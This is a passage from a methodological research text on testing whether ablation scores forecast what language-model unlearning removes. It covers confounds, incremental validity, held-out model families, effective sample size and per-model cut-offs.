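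Collateral damage can't be compared by general usefulness if every run is fixed at 95 percent on that measure. To test the second forecast, researchers should instead compare damage at equal forgetting, as Wybitul and colleagues did when they compared their six models at the same rise in biology loss. They should also check a few results against runs that actually stopped early, because a blend is not quite the same as a model whose unlearning stopped at that point.

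### What the ablation score adds

Ablation and unlearning scores can correlate for a trivial reason. If *S* is the model's starting accuracy on a target, *A* its accuracy under ablation and *U* its accuracy after unlearning, then the forecast is *S* − *A* and the outcome is *S* − *U*. Both contain *S*. Suppose the three accuracies are unrelated and vary equally from target to target. The two differences will still have a correlation of

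variance of *S* ÷ (variance of *S* + variance of *A*) = 1/2

*Linguistic Loopholes in LLM Unlearning* (2026) taught models facts in one language, unlearned them, and compared how much the score in each other language rose after teaching with how much it fell after unlearning. When the question changed language but the answer did not, the rank correlations were between 0.86 and 0.99. Both the rise and the fall are calculated from the score between teaching and unlearning, a difficulty the paper itself points out.

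The remedy is to predict the loss from cheap information first, including the starting accuracy, and only then add the ablation score:

- Forecast 1: loss predicted from starting accuracy, the model's confidence, how often the fact appeared in training, and its similarity to the retain set
- Forecast 2: the same information plus the ablation score

Once the forecast includes *S*, adding the ablation result can improve it only through the part that *S* cannot explain. The gain from the first forecast to the second is the incremental validity of ablation. Hase and colleagues reported their tracing results this way, and Lineweaver and colleagues did the same for the Wada test.

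The easily obtained information may predict a good deal. In the larger model that Boglioni and colleagues tested, SimNPO and the oracle seemed to leave largely the same people's email addresses recoverable, although the two methods changed very different weights. The numbers were small, but the overlap suggests that some facts are hard to remove whichever weights researchers change. Another easily measured predictor is how much small random changes to the weights disturb an answer. Difficulty scores based on this measure had a weak negative correlation (−0.27) with the circuit-based scores described above, so at least one of the two must be a poor general guide to difficulty.

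To guard against overfitting, the researchers should measure the gain on models that played no part in the fitting. Models in one family, such as Llama, often share training data and design. It is therefore best to set aside a whole family, fit both forecasts on the others, predict the losses in the missing family, and repeat this for each family in turn. For each forecast they calculate

share explained = 1 − (squared errors of the forecast ÷ squared errors from predicting the average loss)

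where the average comes from the families used in the fitting. If the cheap information explains 30 percent of the variation in unseen families and adding ablation raises this to 38 percent, the gain is 8 points. The share can also be negative, which means that the forecast did worse than simply predicting the average.

### Many targets in few models

Suppose the researchers test 20 targets in each of 6 models. They have 120 results, but results from one model tend to resemble each other, because some models lose everything easily and others hardly anything. If the correlation between results from the same model is 0.3, the standard formula gives

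effective number = total results ÷ (1 + (targets per model − 1) × correlation) = 120 ÷ (1 + 19 × 0.3) ≈ 18

The 120 results carry about as much information as 18 independent ones, so a correlation between forecast and loss would have to reach 0.47 to be statistically significant. With 120 independent results, 0.18 would be enough.

Adding targets hardly helps, but adding models does:

| Models | Targets in each | Total results | Effective number |
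|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 20 | 120 | 18 |
| 6 | 1,000 | 6,000 | 20 |
| 20 | 6 | 120 | 48 |
| 60 | 2 | 120 | 92 |

The figure of 18 applies to an average, or to a predictor that has the same value for every target in a model, such as the model's size. An ablation score also varies within each model, so the effective number of results is usually higher. If the ablation scores also have a within-model correlation of 0.3, the divisor is about 1 + 19 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 2.7, and the 120 results are equivalent to about 44 independent ones. But if ablation predicts well in some models and badly in others, the researchers still have only six models for judging how well it will predict in a seventh.

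Twenty models with six targets each would be a reasonable compromise. For one unlearning method, that requires 120 aimed runs, 360 random-region runs (three per target), and 200 neutral runs (ten per model), for a total of 680. The same neutral runs can be used for every target in a model as long as the components are similar in size. Using small models would make this many runs practical, though the result might not hold for large ones.

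### Results for and against ablation

Before the study, the researchers should decide how large a gain would justify the extra work, say 5 percentage points of variation explained in unseen families. The possible results then have different consequences:

| Result in unseen families | Conclusion |
|---|---|
| Gain clearly above 5 points for aimed runs, and much smaller for random-region runs | Ablation predicts what unlearning that component will remove |
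| Gain clearly above 5 points for both kinds of run | Ablation predicts which targets are easy to remove, but not where to intervene |
| Gain clearly below 5 points | Cheap information is enough |
| Range of plausible gains includes 5 points | The study is too small to decide |

Even the first result wouldn't prove that targeting the component is the best way to unlearn. A score could accurately predict the size of the loss when targeting random regions causes equally large losses, so the researchers also need to compare the average losses from targeted and random-region runs.

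The third result would count against ablation as a forecast. To establish it, the researchers would have to show that the whole range of plausible gains lies below their threshold; a nonsignificant gain alone would not be enough. They should run the same analysis for collateral damage, which ablation may predict more or less accurately, and repeat both analyses after a fixed amount of further training. If the gain appears immediately after unlearning but disappears after the further training, ablation predicts only a temporary loss.

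### Why one cut-off may not suit every model

The same fall in accuracy after ablation can mean different things in different models, so a fixed threshold, such as expecting unlearning to succeed whenever accuracy falls by at least 10 points, can mislead. Suppose that ablating random units lowers accuracy by 2 points on average in one model, with a standard deviation of 2, and by 9 points in another, with a standard deviation of 3. A fall of 10 points is then four standard deviations above the random average in the first model, but only a third of a standard deviation above it in the second.

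Measuring the fall against random ablations in the same model corrects for this, but not for the choice of replacement value. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* compared the damage from zero and mean ablation in seven models. The correlation between the two was at least 0.988 in five models, but 0.766 in Gemma and 0.541 in GPT-2, whose average activations are often far from zero. A cut-off based on zero ablation might therefore work equally well with mean ablation in Llama but fail in GPT-2.

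How easily each model unlearns also affects the test. Suppose unlearning removes 95 percent of targets in one model and 40 percent in another. In the first model, predicting success for every target would be right 95 percent of the time, which is hard to beat, and a cut-off that suits the second model would probably give many false warnings. The ablation score may still rank the targets correctly within each model, so researchers should report how well it ranks targets in each unseen model separately from how well a cut-off from other models performs. If only the ranking carries over, a developer could unlearn a few trial targets in copies of the new model and use the results to set its cut-off.
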